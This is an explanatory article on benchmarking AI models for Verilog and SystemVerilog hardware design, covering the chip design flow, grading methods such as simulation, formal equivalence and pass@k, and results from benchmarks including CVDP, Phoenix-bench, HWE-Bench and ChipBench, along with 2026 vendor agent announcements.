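# Evaluating AI code assistants on Verilog and SystemVerilog: timing closure, waveform debugging and testbench generation

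## How Verilog code becomes a chip, and how AI is tested on it

Verilog and SystemVerilog are hardware description languages (HDLs). Engineers use them to describe digital circuits as text, and software tools turn that text into the layout of a chip. SystemVerilog extends Verilog, mostly with features for testing designs. Because the descriptions are text, the large language models that write software can also write circuit descriptions, look for bugs in them and build tests for them. Since 2023, researchers have published benchmarks that measure how well the models do these tasks. Understanding the scores requires some knowledge of what a circuit description is, how it is prepared for manufacturing, and how answers are graded.

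### Parts that all work at once

A Verilog file describes parts of a chip that all work at the same time, unlike a Python program, which runs one step after another. Some of these parts are registers, small storage elements that take in a new value at each tick of a shared clock (the "clock edge") and hold it until the next tick. The registers are connected by combinational logic, which consists of gates whose outputs depend only on their present inputs. Most design work happens at the register-transfer level (RTL), where the designer specifies what moves between registers on each clock cycle and a tool chooses the gates.

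Two lines of code are enough to show how this differs from software. Suppose register `a` holds 3, register `b` holds 5, and the designer wants them to exchange values:

```
always @(posedge clk) begin
  a <= b;
  b <= a;
end
```

The first line means "at every rising edge of the clock". The operator `<=` is a nonblocking assignment. *Nonblocking Assignments in Verilog Synthesis, Coding Styles That Kill!* (Cummings, 2000) explains that the simulator evaluates every right-hand side at the start of the time step and updates the left-hand sides at the end. Here the right-hand sides are 5 and 3, so `a` becomes 5, `b` becomes 3, and the swap works, just as it would with two wires crossing between two real registers.

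With `=`, the blocking assignment, in place of `<=`, the simulator finishes the first line before it starts the second. `a` becomes 5, then `b` copies the new value of `a`, so the 3 is lost. A programmer would fix this with a temporary variable, and lecture slides from the University of Washington (2007) include that version. The slides also cover a harder case, in which the two assignments sit in separate `always` blocks. The Verilog standard lets a simulator run such blocks in either order, so with blocking assignments the result depends on which block runs first. Cummings gives an example where two registers start at 0 and 1 and each copies the other. Both end at 1 or both end at 0, depending on the simulator. He also shows a chain of three registers that a tool builds as a single register when the code uses blocking assignments in the obvious order.

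His rule is to use nonblocking assignment for clocked logic and blocking assignment for combinational logic. Language models have often broken it. *Understanding and Mitigating Errors of LLM-Generated RTL Code* (2025) attributes these errors to the shortage of Verilog in training data and reports far fewer of them in larger models such as GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4 Turbo dates from 2023, so checking for this error is probably a weak test of models from late 2026. But the underlying skill, keeping track of many things that change together, matters in nearly every task below.

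### A 4-bit counter, from specification to silicon

*A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (Zheng, Imperial and colleagues, 2026) describes all of the many stages from idea to chip. Even a very small design goes through every one of them.

**Specification.** A specification might read, "The counter goes from 0 to 15 and wraps back to 0. It goes up by one on each clock edge while `en` is high. `clr` sets it to zero." This leaves undefined what happens when `clr` and `en` are both high, and whether `clr` acts at once or waits for the clock edge. No tool reports a gap like this. A colleague may notice it in review, or nobody does until two modules turn out to handle the same case differently.

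**RTL.** The designer writes:

```
module count4 (input clk, input clr, input en,
               output reg [3:0] q);
  always @(posedge clk)
    if (clr)     q <= 4'd0;
    else if (en) q <= q + 4'd1;
endmodule
```

In the code, `clr` takes priority and takes effect only at the clock edge. A compiler reports spelling mistakes and undeclared signals. A linter, a tool that looks for suspicious code, can report mismatched widths. If the designer had typed `[2:0]`, the register would have three bits and the count would return to 0 after 7. That is legal Verilog, so a compiler may accept it.

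**Simulation.** A testbench is code that drives the inputs of the design under test and checks its outputs. Here it would toggle `clk`, vary `clr` and `en`, and compare `q` on every cycle with a reference model, a trusted description of the correct behaviour. For the counter, that model is one line of arithmetic modulo 16. The simulator reports any mismatch and when it happened. It can also save a waveform, the record of every signal over time, usually in a text format called VCD. The engineer works back through the waveform from the symptom to the cause. The testbench can also be at fault. One that stops after ten cycles never tests the wrap from 15 to 0, so it passes a counter that sticks at 15. Coverage reports, which list what the tests exercised, help engineers find such gaps.

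**Synthesis.** A synthesis tool, such as the open-source Yosys, translates the RTL into a netlist, a list of gates and their connections. The counter becomes four one-bit registers and a few gates that add one. Problems arise at this stage when the code describes hardware the designer did not intend. For example, if a combinational block does not assign a value to an output in some case, the tool adds a latch, an extra storage element, to hold the previous value. The tool records the latch in the synthesis log. A separate equivalence-checking tool verifies that the netlist behaves as the RTL does.

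**Place and route.** Another tool positions each gate on the chip and draws the wires between the gates. The layout may have too little room for the wires, or contain shapes that the factory cannot make. Design-rule checkers detect those shapes, and a "layout versus schematic" check detects any difference between the layout and the netlist.

**Static timing analysis.** The top bit of the counter flips only when the three lower bits are all 1, so a signal has to travel from the lowest register through the adding logic to the highest before the next clock edge. A timing analyser adds up the delays along every such path, without simulating anything, and reports the slack, which is the time to spare. Negative slack means the path is too slow. Four bits should give no trouble at ordinary clock speeds, but a 64-bit counter written the same way might be too slow, and the chip would then fail even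 though the code was correct in every simulation. A designer can fix this by rearranging the circuit, perhaps by splitting the count into shorter pieces, to make each path faster without changing what the circuit does.

**Manufacture.** The engineers send the finished layout to the factory ("tapeout") and test the real chips some months later. If an earlier check fails, they may have to redo one or more stages, but fixing a fault found in the real chips also means paying the factory again.

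### What a late error costs

Engineers can't change the gates and wires of a finished chip the way they can patch software. Firmware can sometimes work around a fault, and engineers can reload the circuit on a family of chips called FPGAs. Otherwise, the company has to correct the layout and manufacture the chip again, which engineers call a respin. The standard example of an expensive chip bug is the Pentium division bug of 1994, which reportedly cost Intel about $475 million, a figure that Liu, Lu and colleagues repeat in *LLM-Assisted Circuit Verification*.

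Projects therefore spend much of their time looking for errors beforehand. Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), a survey of 604 qualified participants, puts verification at roughly half of project time. Research papers still cite older figures of 60 to 70%. In the same survey, only 5% of chip teams said their first manufactured version was good enough, down from 14.4% in 2024, according to the blog post that announced the results, Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026). The exact numbers deserve some caution because Siemens sells verification tools and the answers are self-reported, but even with a generous allowance for that, most chips go back to the factory at least once.

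Testing a single module would miss some of these failures. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) describes products that fail even though each block is correct and the coverage goals are met, because problems arise in the interactions between hardware, firmware and power management under real workloads.

### The skills this work needs

The counter has already called for most of them:

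- Cycle-by-cycle reasoning. `q` shows the new count after the edge at which `en` was high, and logic that reads `q` at that same edge still gets the old one. Off-by-one-cycle errors come from losing track of this.
- Tracing signals through a hierarchy of modules. In a real chip the counter sits inside a module inside another module, and its `en` may start life three levels up under a different name.
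- Reading waveforms. Liu, Cummings and Vadlamudi (2026), in *WaveformQA*, break this down into relating many signals to one another, computing exact times within a window, and counting events on signals that can be 0, 1, unknown or undriven. Their recordings, from five open-source processors, hold between 338 and 4,185 signals each.
- Building stimulus and checkers. Stimulus has to reach the awkward cases (the wrap at 15, `clr` and `en` together), and the checker has to know the right answer without copying it from the design.
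- Reading timing reports, which means finding the slow path and then the lines of RTL that produced it. The report names gates and wires, many of which never appeared in the source code.
- Restructuring a circuit without changing its function, as with the 64-bit counter.

*Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems* (CVDP), by Pinckney, Deng and colleagues (2025) at the chip company Nvidia, is the broadest attempt to turn such a list into a test. About 35 hardware engineers wrote 1,313 problems, and the team kept 783 of them, in 13 categories. Nine categories ask for code: completing a module, writing one from a specification, modifying one, combining existing ones, improving one, writing stimulus, writing checkers, writing assertions (statements that must hold whenever the circuit runs) and fixing bugs. The other four test comprehension, for example by asking which part of a specification a piece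 of code implements. No category covers reading waveforms or timing after layout, so evidence on those two skills has to come from elsewhere.

### How graders decide that an answer is right

The easiest check to run is whether the code compiles. This catches typing mistakes and undeclared names but doesn't test the code's behaviour, so the 3-bit counter above would pass.

The usual way to check a model's circuit is to simulate it against hidden tests. In CVDP, the grader typically runs a Python script that the model isn't shown, which drives the circuit and compares its outputs with the expected ones. Like unit tests in software, these tests can miss bugs because they usually try only some of the possible inputs. The counter has 16 states and four combinations of `clr` and `en`, so 64 cases cover everything. An adder with two 32-bit inputs has about 1.8 × 10^19 cases, and a simulator running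 a billion cases per second would need about 585 years to try them all. For a circuit like this, the reliability of the result depends on how well the test writer chose the cases.

For *NotSoTiny*, Ghorab, Alberti-Binimelis and colleagues (2025) took designs from Tiny Tapeout, a programme that lets people have small circuits manufactured together on shared wafers. They removed one module from each design and asked models to rewrite it from the surrounding code. Of the answers that compiled, 95 to 97% also passed the testbenches that came with the projects, but those testbenches checked little. The median project had a single assertion, and its tests exercised about 67% of the code. Under a stricter check that required the code to be provably right, the best of eleven open-weight models, Qwen3-Coder with 480 billion parameters, succeeded 23.4% of the time, although its code compiled 86.8%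 of the time.

The stricter check was formal equivalence checking, which tries to prove that the answer behaves the same as a reference design. The tool feeds both circuits the same inputs, compares each pair of outputs, and merges the comparisons into one signal that stays high as long as the circuits agree. A solver then searches for an input that drives the signal low. Any such input is a counterexample, and if the solver proves that none exists, the circuits match. Registers complicate this because they make the outputs depend on earlier inputs. Ghorab and colleagues handle this by induction, showing that the circuits agree from reset and that if they agree on one cycle, they agree on the next. They bound the argument at 30 cycles.

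This method needs a trusted reference and more computing than simulation, as *VeriInteresting* (2026) points out. With the bound at 30 cycles, it may miss a bug that appears only after a long start-up sequence. The tool must also be able to process the design. When Ghorab and colleagues first checked each reference against itself, only 1,114 of 3,062 tasks passed using their general script. An equivalence checker can also be too strict, since it rejects a sensible answer that delivers its result one cycle later than the reference. In NotSoTiny, the models had no written specification and had to infer the missing module's job from its neighbours, so some of that low score probably reflects guesses about intent that a sentence of explanation would have made unnecessary.

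Some benchmarks also grade design quality. *Open-Source LLM-Driven Formal Verification* (2026) describes RTLLM, an early Verilog benchmark, as having goals for syntax, then function, then design quality. To measure quality, the grader runs synthesis and reports figures such as area, delay and power. These figures are useful only if the circuit works, because an empty module has the smallest area. Before place and route, they also depend on estimates of the wiring, so a design that looks fast at this stage can fail timing later.

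CVDP grades written answers differently. When it expects a particular passage of text or code, it uses BLEU, which measures overlap in wording and so penalises a correct answer that is worded differently. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 63% on matching RTL to specifications and GPT-4.1 scored 10%, though GPT-4.1 did slightly better than Claude at answering questions about RTL. The gap in matching scores may come more from how each model lays out its answers than from what it understands. For open questions, another model, OpenAI's o4-mini, compared each answer with a reference answer. All eight model configurations scored between 68% and 89%. One of them was o4-mini itself, which scored highest on RTL questions and tied for highest on testbench questions. Pinckney and colleagues write that the reliability of these scores needs more study, which seems right.

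### Counting successes: pass@k

Models give different answers to the same prompt, so researchers sample several and report pass@k, the estimated chance that at least one of k answers passes. The usual formula comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), and hardware benchmarks such as *HLS-Eval* (2025) have taken it over. For n samples, of which c pass,

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

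where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the chance that k answers drawn from the pool all fail. Researchers compute this for each problem and average over the benchmark.

If 3 of 10 samples pass and k = 5, there are C(7, 5) = 21 ways to draw five failures and C(10, 5) = 252 ways to draw any five samples, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. A simpler calculation uses the success rate of 0.3 directly and gives 1 − 0.7^5, or about 0.83. This method underestimates pass@5 on average, so the field uses the longer formula.

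The same model has a pass@1 of 0.3 and a pass@5 of 0.92 on the same problem. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt is correct, while pass@5 is the chance that at least one of five is. The higher score is useful to an engineer who can identify a correct answer among the five. In hardware, that requires a good testbench, which often takes the most work. CVDP reports pass@1, estimated from five samples per problem.

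### Single answers and agents

In the tests described so far, the model reads a prompt and writes one answer. An agent works in a loop: it reads files, edits them, runs a simulator or another tool, looks at the output and tries again. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes agents as operating "over many turns". The harness is the program around the model that supplies the instructions and tools and runs the loop. (Pinckney and colleagues use "test harness" to mean their hidden grading scripts.) Working in a loop is closer to what engineers do, since hardly anyone writes a module correctly without simulating it. One practical limit is how much text a model can take in at once, and Zheng and colleagues note that large designs, waveforms and tool logs can exceed it.

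CVDP has 617 problems that a model answers in a single response and 166 for agents, in which the model gets a small project in an isolated container and can run tools there. The scores published in June 2025 for the agent problems also came from single responses, because Pinckney and colleagues knew of no open-source, general-purpose hardware agent they could run.

Software agents are usually tested on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 reviewed issues from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets an issue and the code from before the fix, and must write a patch that passes tests it cannot see. OpenAI released the set in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), it attributed the decision to faulty tests and to models having seen the fixes in training.

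Scores on SWE-bench Verified also depend on the harness. In February 2026 the research institute Epoch AI overhauled its harness, test environments and token limits, then reran key models. Performance improved significantly, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page. An agent's score therefore measures the model and harness together, and two published scores for the same model can differ because one test gave it better tools.

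## Three views of what the hardware scores show

Published scores for AI on hardware tasks range from over 95% on the older module-writing benchmarks to under 40% on some newer ones. The low scores have at least three possible explanations. Hardware may be a different kind of engineering, so skill at software does not carry over. Coding agents may already have most of the skill they need and lack only tools, feedback and training data. Or the tests may not measure engineering well enough to show which of these is true. Each explanation implies different results as models and tests improve.

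### Hardware is a different kind of engineering

Zou, Yu and colleagues (2026) write in *Is Agentic AI Ready for Real-World Hardware Engineering?* that "software and hardware are fundamentally different engineering tasks." They built Phoenix-bench, in which an agent has to fix a bug given a bug report and the complete Verilog or SystemVerilog project. Four pairings of agent and model that resolve 60 to 73% of the Python issues in SWE-bench Verified scored 37 to 58 percentage points lower on Phoenix-bench.

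Their explanation is that bugs spread differently in hardware than in software. In a Python program, functions call one another, and an error usually shows up somewhere along the chain of calls, which Python prints if the program crashes. The modules in a circuit all run at once instead of calling one another, and a wrong value produced in one passes along wires through several more before anyone sees a wrong output.

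Suppose the 4-bit counter from the previous section sits inside a timer, and a user reports that the timer stops at 11 when it should stop at 10. An agent searches the project for "count", opens the counter's file and finds the line that adds one. That line is correct. The counter runs one cycle too long because its `en` input goes low a cycle late. One level up, another file connects `en` to a wire called `run`. A level above that, `run` connects to the `busy` output of a separate control module, which contains the mistake. To find it, the agent has to follow one signal under three names through files that are mostly lists of connections. If the agent instead changes the counter to stop early, this timer will work, but every other circuit that uses the counter will break.

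Zou and colleagues report that agents tend to stop too soon. On SWE-bench, an agent reaches the faulty function after opening one or two files. On Phoenix-bench, it searches the same way but stops at the file where the symptom appears, without tracing the signal back from there. Many of the failures also involve mistakes with no close equivalent in ordinary Python code, such as a connection with different bit widths in two modules, or a reset signal with the wrong polarity, which can hold a module in reset when it should be running. Agents that depend on software-style structure did especially badly. KGCompass, which uses a knowledge graph of the project to find the relevant code, resolved at most 7.2% of the issues with any of the four models tested.

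If this view is right, the gap should persist as software scores rise. A model that went from 70% to 95% on Python issues would still score far lower on hardware, and most of its remaining failures would involve bugs that cross module boundaries.

The Phoenix-bench results don't fully support a prediction that strong. Zou and colleagues attribute the failures to where agents stop looking, "rather than a capability gap in the underlying LLM". With GPT-5.2 in all eight harnesses, the resolved rate ranged from 6.3% in the worst to 33.9% in the best. Developers can probably train away a bad search habit, or avoid it by writing a harness that follows wires. The gap would last only if models trained mostly on sequential programs also find it hard to reason about many things changing in parallel. That is plausible, but a comparison of total scores can't establish it. The software scores may also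 be too high, since OpenAI found that models had seen some of the SWE-bench Verified fixes in training. Part of the drop from software to hardware could therefore be because models can't rely on remembered answers.

### Coding agents already have most of the skill

The optimistic view is based on the similarity between software and hardware engineering. In both, the engineer reads an unfamiliar project, guesses at a cause, edits the code, runs a test and tries again. A good coding agent already does all of this, and on this view it does worse on hardware because it works under worse conditions.

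Agents can run a Python project's tests with free tools, but many chip projects depend on licensed commercial simulators. Models also have much less public hardware code to learn from. *HWE-Bench* (Cui, Hou and colleagues, 2026) cites a count in which standard code collections hold 100 to 1,000 times fewer Verilog and SystemVerilog files than Python files. Chip companies worsen the shortage by keeping most of their best designs private.

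Two benchmark results fit this account. When Zou and colleagues let agents read the simulator's log after an attempt and make one correction, resolved rates rose by 42 to 45 points. That hint was unusually generous, because the log came from the same tests that graded the fix and could identify the faulty line and the expected value. In HWE-Bench, by Cui and colleagues, agents repair bugs in large open-source chip projects and can run hardware tools as they work. The best agent, GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex, resolved 70.7% of the tasks. Cui and colleagues do not argue for the optimistic view themselves, and much of their analysis concerns where agents fail.

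#### What the tool companies announced in 2026

The companies that sell chip-design software have the strongest commercial interest in this view. In 2026, the three largest, Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens, all promoted AI agents for design and verification with ambitious claims.

In June, Cadence announced what its headline called the industry's first "fully autonomous virtual engineer" for chip design (Design & Reuse, *Cadence Unveils Industry’s First Fully Autonomous Virtual Engineer for Chip Design*). The product combines Cadence's existing tools with Nvidia's Nemotron language models and lets customers run simulations in automated workflows (Evertiq, *Cadence unveils fully autonomous virtual engineer for chip design*, 2026). At a trade conference in July, Synopsys (2026) presented agents, also using Nemotron models, that it described as "fully autonomous, long-running". It also offered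 another set of workflows, developed with Microsoft, for customers to evaluate on the Microsoft Discovery platform (Silicon Semiconductor, *Synopsys advances agentic AI chip design with AMD and Microsoft*, 2026). Siemens described its agents as providing "Verification and Fixes While Engineers Sleep" in a headline (Design & Reuse, *Siemens Automates Chip Design with AI Agents*).

Synopsys followed in September with Autopilot, a platform of seven specialised agents that work alongside a customer's own models and data. *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* (Downing, 2026) gives the end of 2026 as the target for general availability.

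Downing's *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026*, an independent overview, finds that the three companies announcing "autonomous" agents mean different things by the word, and that their agents "all answer to older tools". In practice, an agent may choose what to try next, but an established simulator or timing analyser still determines whether the attempt worked. People also remain involved. Synopsys's agents, for example, have checkpoints that the customer can configure, according to Design & Reuse's *Inside Synopsys’ AgentEngineer*. "Autonomous" is probably best read as "works for a long time without instructions", which is useful but a smaller claim than replacing an engineer.

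Two of the products closely match what coding agents are supposed to lack. GPT-Synopsys, a model that Synopsys (2026) and OpenAI announced on September 30 as part of a multi-year agreement, is meant to supply the missing tools. *OpenAI 同新思达成合作，共同开发 GPT-Synopsys 芯片设计模型* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives the terms. OpenAI gets a licence to Synopsys's design tools, and the companies will share the revenue. They intend the model to use the tools as an expert would. An engineer sets a goal, and agents run the tools, interpret the results, change the design and repeat until they have a checked result for the engineer to review.

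Cadence's Maestro, from October, addresses the missing data. Cadence fine-tuned this family of models for chip design, and customers can train them further on their own designs without sending anything off-site. Cadence claims up to 30% higher-quality results than a general-purpose model and up to five times the token efficiency (tokens are the units of text a model reads and writes) (Downing, 2026, *Cadence reveals Maestro, fine-tuned AI models*). Both figures describe the best case, so a typical customer should expect less. "Quality" could also mean several things in chip design, from the number of bugs to the area of the finished circuit.

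Neither Zou and colleagues nor Cui and colleagues tested any of these products. The scores on their two benchmarks come from general coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, so they are not evidence for or against what the tool companies say about their own agents.

#### What OpenAI reported about real chips

OpenAI published more specific evidence in its November 2026 post *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models*. The post describes work on Jalapeño, OpenAI's first custom chip for running AI models, and on AMD processors. *AI开始优化芯片“大脑”* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, gives a detailed account.

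OpenAI began using GPT-4o on the Jalapeño chip in early 2025. The models reworked arithmetic circuits such as adders and multipliers. One multiplier came out about 15% smaller after synthesis and delivered its result in one clock cycle instead of two. An adder shrank by about the same amount and still took two cycles. OpenAI estimates that the models' changes cut the area of logic cells by about 13% in the chip's vector unit and 10% in its matrix unit, and it says that work on the manufactured chips confirmed the improvements.

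For AMD, OpenAI's models rewrote the SystemVerilog of important blocks in a flagship graphics processor that engineers had already optimised heavily. The best result was a 14% improvement in PPA (power, performance and area). OpenAI equates this with about a year of normal design progress, achieved in less than five months. AMD used some of the changes in a design that it recently sent for manufacture, and put others into its production files for later versions. Gains on blocks of a future AMD flagship CPU were in single digits. The 14% is the highest figure for any block, though the headline of Ferreira (2026), *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA*, could give the impression that the whole processor improved by that much.

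This is good evidence that general models can do valuable hardware work. Respins are expensive, so a company doesn't send altered circuits to a factory lightly. It also matters that the work started with GPT-4o, a 2024 model far behind current ones.

But improving a working circuit is a favourable task for an AI. The original is a trusted reference, so an equivalence checker can reject any rewrite that changes the behaviour, and a synthesis tool can measure whether the new version is smaller. The models can propose many versions, and engineers need to keep only the best. An engineer hunting for a bug has no such reference, because the existing circuit is wrong. The figures are also gains on selected blocks, and they can't be converted into a success rate to compare with the benchmark scores. OpenAI's post also covers broader work, including designing a processor core from a specification,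 which is closer to what the tool companies promise.

If the optimistic view is right, the gap between software and hardware scores should shrink quickly as models improve and gain access to simulators. Newer models should do much better on the same Phoenix-bench tasks, even without special training in Verilog, and ordinary simulator output should give them a large part of the gain that Zou and colleagues got from the grading log. The optimistic view would be less plausible if strong models with good tools still got stuck on bugs that cross several modules.

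### The tests do not yet measure engineering

The two views above take the scores more or less at face value. *ChipBench* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) argues that the established benchmarks can't support any conclusions about industrial work, for three reasons.

The tasks are too simple. Modules in the established Verilog benchmarks have 10 to 76 lines and never contain other modules, and many come from coding contests. Typical industrial modules reportedly exceed 10,000 lines and rely on many smaller ones. That figure sounds more like the size of a large block than of a single module, but the gap is so large that this hardly matters. The best systems already pass over 95% of the older tasks, so those benchmarks can no longer distinguish good systems from better ones.

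The benchmarks also test the wrong task. Yu and colleagues think companies will be slow to let models write whole designs, because one missed bug can be so expensive. Debugging help would fit into existing work more easily, but the benchmarks they criticise only test whether models can write new code.

Finally, they complain that nobody tests whether AI can write reference models, which is the verification engineers' job. They cite industry figures of one to five verification engineers per designer. By those figures, a benchmark that covers only the designer's work leaves out at least half of the people involved.

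ChipBench is their replacement, and it has tasks of all three kinds. The multi-agent system MAGE scores 95% on the older VerilogEval benchmark but scored only 37% on ChipBench's module-writing tasks. ChipBench is still only a modest step towards industrial practice, because its 44 modules average 62 lines and some of them come from online programming sites too.

The grading matters as much as the task, as the stricter check in NotSoTiny showed.

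The two bug-fixing benchmarks give stronger evidence than anything in ChipBench that scores depend on the test as well as the model. Claude Code resolved 38.6% of the issues in Phoenix-bench with Claude Opus 4.7, and 68.1% in HWE-Bench with the older Opus 4.6. Both benchmarks take real bugs from open-source hardware projects and run the patched code to see whether the fix works. The newer model is very unlikely to be 30 points worse at this, so most of the difference must come from the choice of bugs and the test conditions, including the wording of the bug reports. For HWE-Bench, Cui and colleagues used a model to rewrite every report as a self-contained problem statement, because the originals are often incomplete. For Phoenix-bench, Zou and colleagues gave their agents the original issue text. An agent that is good at hardware can still fail on a vague report, so poor tests can make models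 look worse than they are, as well as better.

If this view is right, pass rates and rankings will change as the tests become more realistic. Lower pass rates would be weak evidence for it, since almost any harder test lowers the scores. Changes in rankings would be more informative. If the same models came out on top in every benchmark, even the simple benchmarks would be measuring something that matters in real work, but if the order changed a lot, a company choosing a model could learn little from the simple ones. However, ChipBench has only 44 modules, so models a few points apart could change places by chance.

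### Questions that divide the views

The three views can all be partly true. Seven narrower questions help to work out how much each one explains:

- **Does module-writing skill hold up on realistic designs?** A fall in scores when modules have to work together would suggest that hardware is different. If scores recover once the specification is clearer, the test was at fault.
- **Does repair skill carry over from software?** The fair comparison uses the same model and harness on both sides, with fixes of similar size.
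- **How much does feedback add?** The optimistic view needs large gains from the output that engineers normally see, and not only from the log of the grading test.
- **Can models use waveforms?** A model that can't read them will have trouble tracing exactly the bugs that Zou and colleagues describe.
- **Do their testbenches find bugs?** An agent whose tests miss bugs can't tell when its own work is finished, which matters for anything sold as autonomous.
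- **Can they close timing?** Smaller and faster arithmetic blocks are encouraging here, though a whole chip has to meet its timing after layout, on every path.
- **Are the tests sound?** If reference answers are wrong or correct solutions fail, the answers to the other six questions change as well.

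## Writing a single module from a specification

Writing a module from a description is the oldest test of AI on hardware design, and models score higher on it than on almost any other task in the field. It is unclear whether they score as well when the modules are longer, contain other modules or come from real processors.

### The early benchmarks

VerilogEval appeared in 2023 and is still the most widely used benchmark. In each of its 156 problems, the model writes one module from an English description. The modules are small, with reference solutions averaging 16 lines and 31 logic cells according to Yu and colleagues. A simulator grades each answer by running it and the reference solution on the same inputs and comparing their outputs over time.

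RTLLM, from the same year, had 30 designs (later 50), such as adders, counters and memories. According to *Survey and Benchmarking of Large Language Models for RTL Code Generation* (2025), RTLLM's testbenches mostly check the final value in each test case and do little to check when that value appears.

Scores on VerilogEval and RTLLM rose quickly. Pinckney and colleagues cite 63% for GPT-4o on the VerilogEval problems that start from a written specification. In September 2025, *Survey and Benchmarking of Large Language Models for RTL Code Generation* reported 90% for Claude Sonnet 4 when it could revise its answer up to ten times after seeing simulation results. Without that feedback, it solved 74%, even with five attempts per problem. With feedback, it also reached 96% on RTLLM, but only after the researchers had repaired several prompts and testbenches, including a prompt that left out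 a signal the tests required.

More elaborate systems scored higher. *CHIPCRAFTBRAIN* (Eryilmaz, 2026) describes a system from the company ChipCraftX that coordinates several specialised prompts for Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. It averaged 97.2% on VerilogEval over seven runs, which leaves four or five problems unsolved.

### What single attempts still get wrong

For NVIDIA's *How LLMs Fail and Generalize in RTL Coding for Hardware Design?*, researchers ran 19 models on VerilogEval Human, ten times per problem, and sorted the failures by how far each answer got. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with 90.8% of its answers correct. Its other answers fell into four groups:

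- 2.4% had syntax errors.
- 0.3% were valid text but broke a rule that tools check before simulation.
- 2.2% failed the tests on a problem that the model solved in another attempt.
- 4.2% failed the tests on a problem that it never solved. That is equivalent to six or seven of the 156 problems.

NVIDIA calls 90.8% a strict ceiling and attributes it to gaps in the models' knowledge, because problems that a model never solves "dominate across all model families". However, Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8.4% of its answers to syntax errors and only 3.6% to problems it never solved, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 shows the same pattern. The ceiling also applies only to first attempts. ChipCraftX, which uses Claude models of the same generation, scores well above it, although it has help from error messages and from hints that Eryilmaz developed partly on VerilogEval.

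After reinforcement learning, the open model K2-Think's pass rate rose from 67.1% to 73.1%. Its syntax errors fell from 12.3% to 7.8%, but the share of answers that compiled and then failed the tests rose from 14.0% to 16.7%. Part of that rise follows from the drop in syntax errors, since an answer must compile before it can fail the tests. These failures are harder to find than syntax errors because the compiler doesn't report them.

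### A module that is one cycle late

Many of these surviving errors involve timing. One VerilogEval problem asks for a circuit that finds three-byte messages in a byte stream and raises a signal called `done` for one cycle after the third byte. *Survey and Benchmarking of Large Language Models for RTL Code Generation* reports that models kept raising `done` whenever one input bit was 1, without tracking which byte of the message had arrived.

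A simplified version shows how a more subtle mistake can happen. Suppose the specification reads, "`valid` is high at each clock edge that delivers a byte. At the edge that delivers the fourth byte, `done` goes high for one cycle, and counting starts again." A model might write:

```
module msg4 (input clk, input rst, input valid,
             output reg done);
  reg [2:0] n;
  always @(posedge clk)
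    if (rst) begin
      n <= 0;
      done <= 0;
    end else begin
      done <= 0;
      if (valid) n <= n + 1;
      if (n == 4) begin
        done <= 1;
        n <= 0;
      end
    end
endmodule
```

This code compiles, but `done` goes high one clock edge late. Nonblocking assignments use the values from before the edge, so `n` is still 3 when the fourth byte arrives and the comparison with four fails. The code looks right to a programmer who reads it as adding one and then checking for four.

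A worse problem occurs if a fifth byte arrives at that edge. `n <= 0` overrides `n <= n + 1`, so the circuit never counts the byte. With a byte at every edge, `done` should go high at edges 4, 8 and 12, but it goes high at 5, 10 and 15. Replacing the second condition with `if (valid && n == 3)` fixes this by recognising the fourth byte as it arrives.

A test for this in cocotb, the Python library behind most of CVDP's hidden tests, could be as short as this:

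```
dut.valid.value = 1
for edge in range(1, 13):
    await FallingEdge(dut.clk)
    assert dut.done.value == (edge % 4 == 0)
```

After a reset, the test sends a byte at every rising edge and checks `done` half a cycle later. The wrong module fails at edge 4. It would pass a less strict test that sends four bytes and accepts `done` whenever it arrives, because tests that look only at final values can miss errors in timing.

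Pinckney and colleagues found a real case of the same kind in CVDP. A model wrote a circuit for brick sort, an algorithm that repeatedly compares neighbouring pairs, but the circuit updated its pass counter one cycle late on each pass. Sorting N numbers takes N passes, so the circuit took N cycles too long and missed the deadline in the specification.

### CVDP: problems that engineers wrote from scratch

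CVDP was meant to be harder than VerilogEval and closer to an engineer's job. Too few good hardware projects are public to collect problems from GitHub, as was done for SWE-bench, so engineers with more than four years of experience wrote them. The problems cover state machines, arithmetic, memories, interconnects and parts of processors.

The team cut the set from 1,313 problems to 783 in two stages. It first removed 78 problems whose reference solution failed the hidden tests or whose unfinished starting code passed them. A language model then scored the rest for ambiguity, consistency and fit to their category, and the team dropped the low scorers. This filter may favour problems that language models find clear. Filtering raised pass rates on the single-answer problems by only about 3 percentage points on average, but by 10 to 14 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in code improvement and debugging,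 so some of the apparent difficulty of hardware came from bad questions.

The first scores, from June 2025, were low:

| Task | Problems | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4.1 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete a module | 94 | 34% | 37% | 24% |
| Write a module from a specification | 78 | 48% | 44% | 31% |
| Modify a module | 56 | 45% | 37% | 36% |
| Improve a module | 41 | 44% | 32% | 20% |
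| Fix a bug | 36 | 53% | 45% | 32% |
| Combine existing modules (agent set) | 26 | 24% | 21% | 25% |
| All single-answer code problems | 494 | 34% | 29% | 23% |

The bottom row also includes the testbench and assertion problems, which pull the averages down.

In the row on combining modules, the model gets working modules and has to connect them into a larger circuit. Claude 3.7 Sonnet managed this 24% of the time, compared with 49% for writing a module from a specification in the same agent set, and it lost its lead over the other models. Since real chips consist of modules inside modules, this is some evidence that hardware is a different kind of engineering. But the prompts for combining modules are nearly three times as long, which may explain part of the gap.

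Newer CVDP results are hard to compare because hardly any two use the same problems. Eryilmaz reports GPT-5 scores on 262 problems in four categories, copied from the paper on ACE-RTL, another hardware agent. In single attempts, GPT-5 solved 43% of the completion problems, 51% of the specification problems, 54% of the modifications and 60% of the bug fixes. Weighted by the number of problems, that is about 50%, a modest gain over the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved about 43% on the same four categories.

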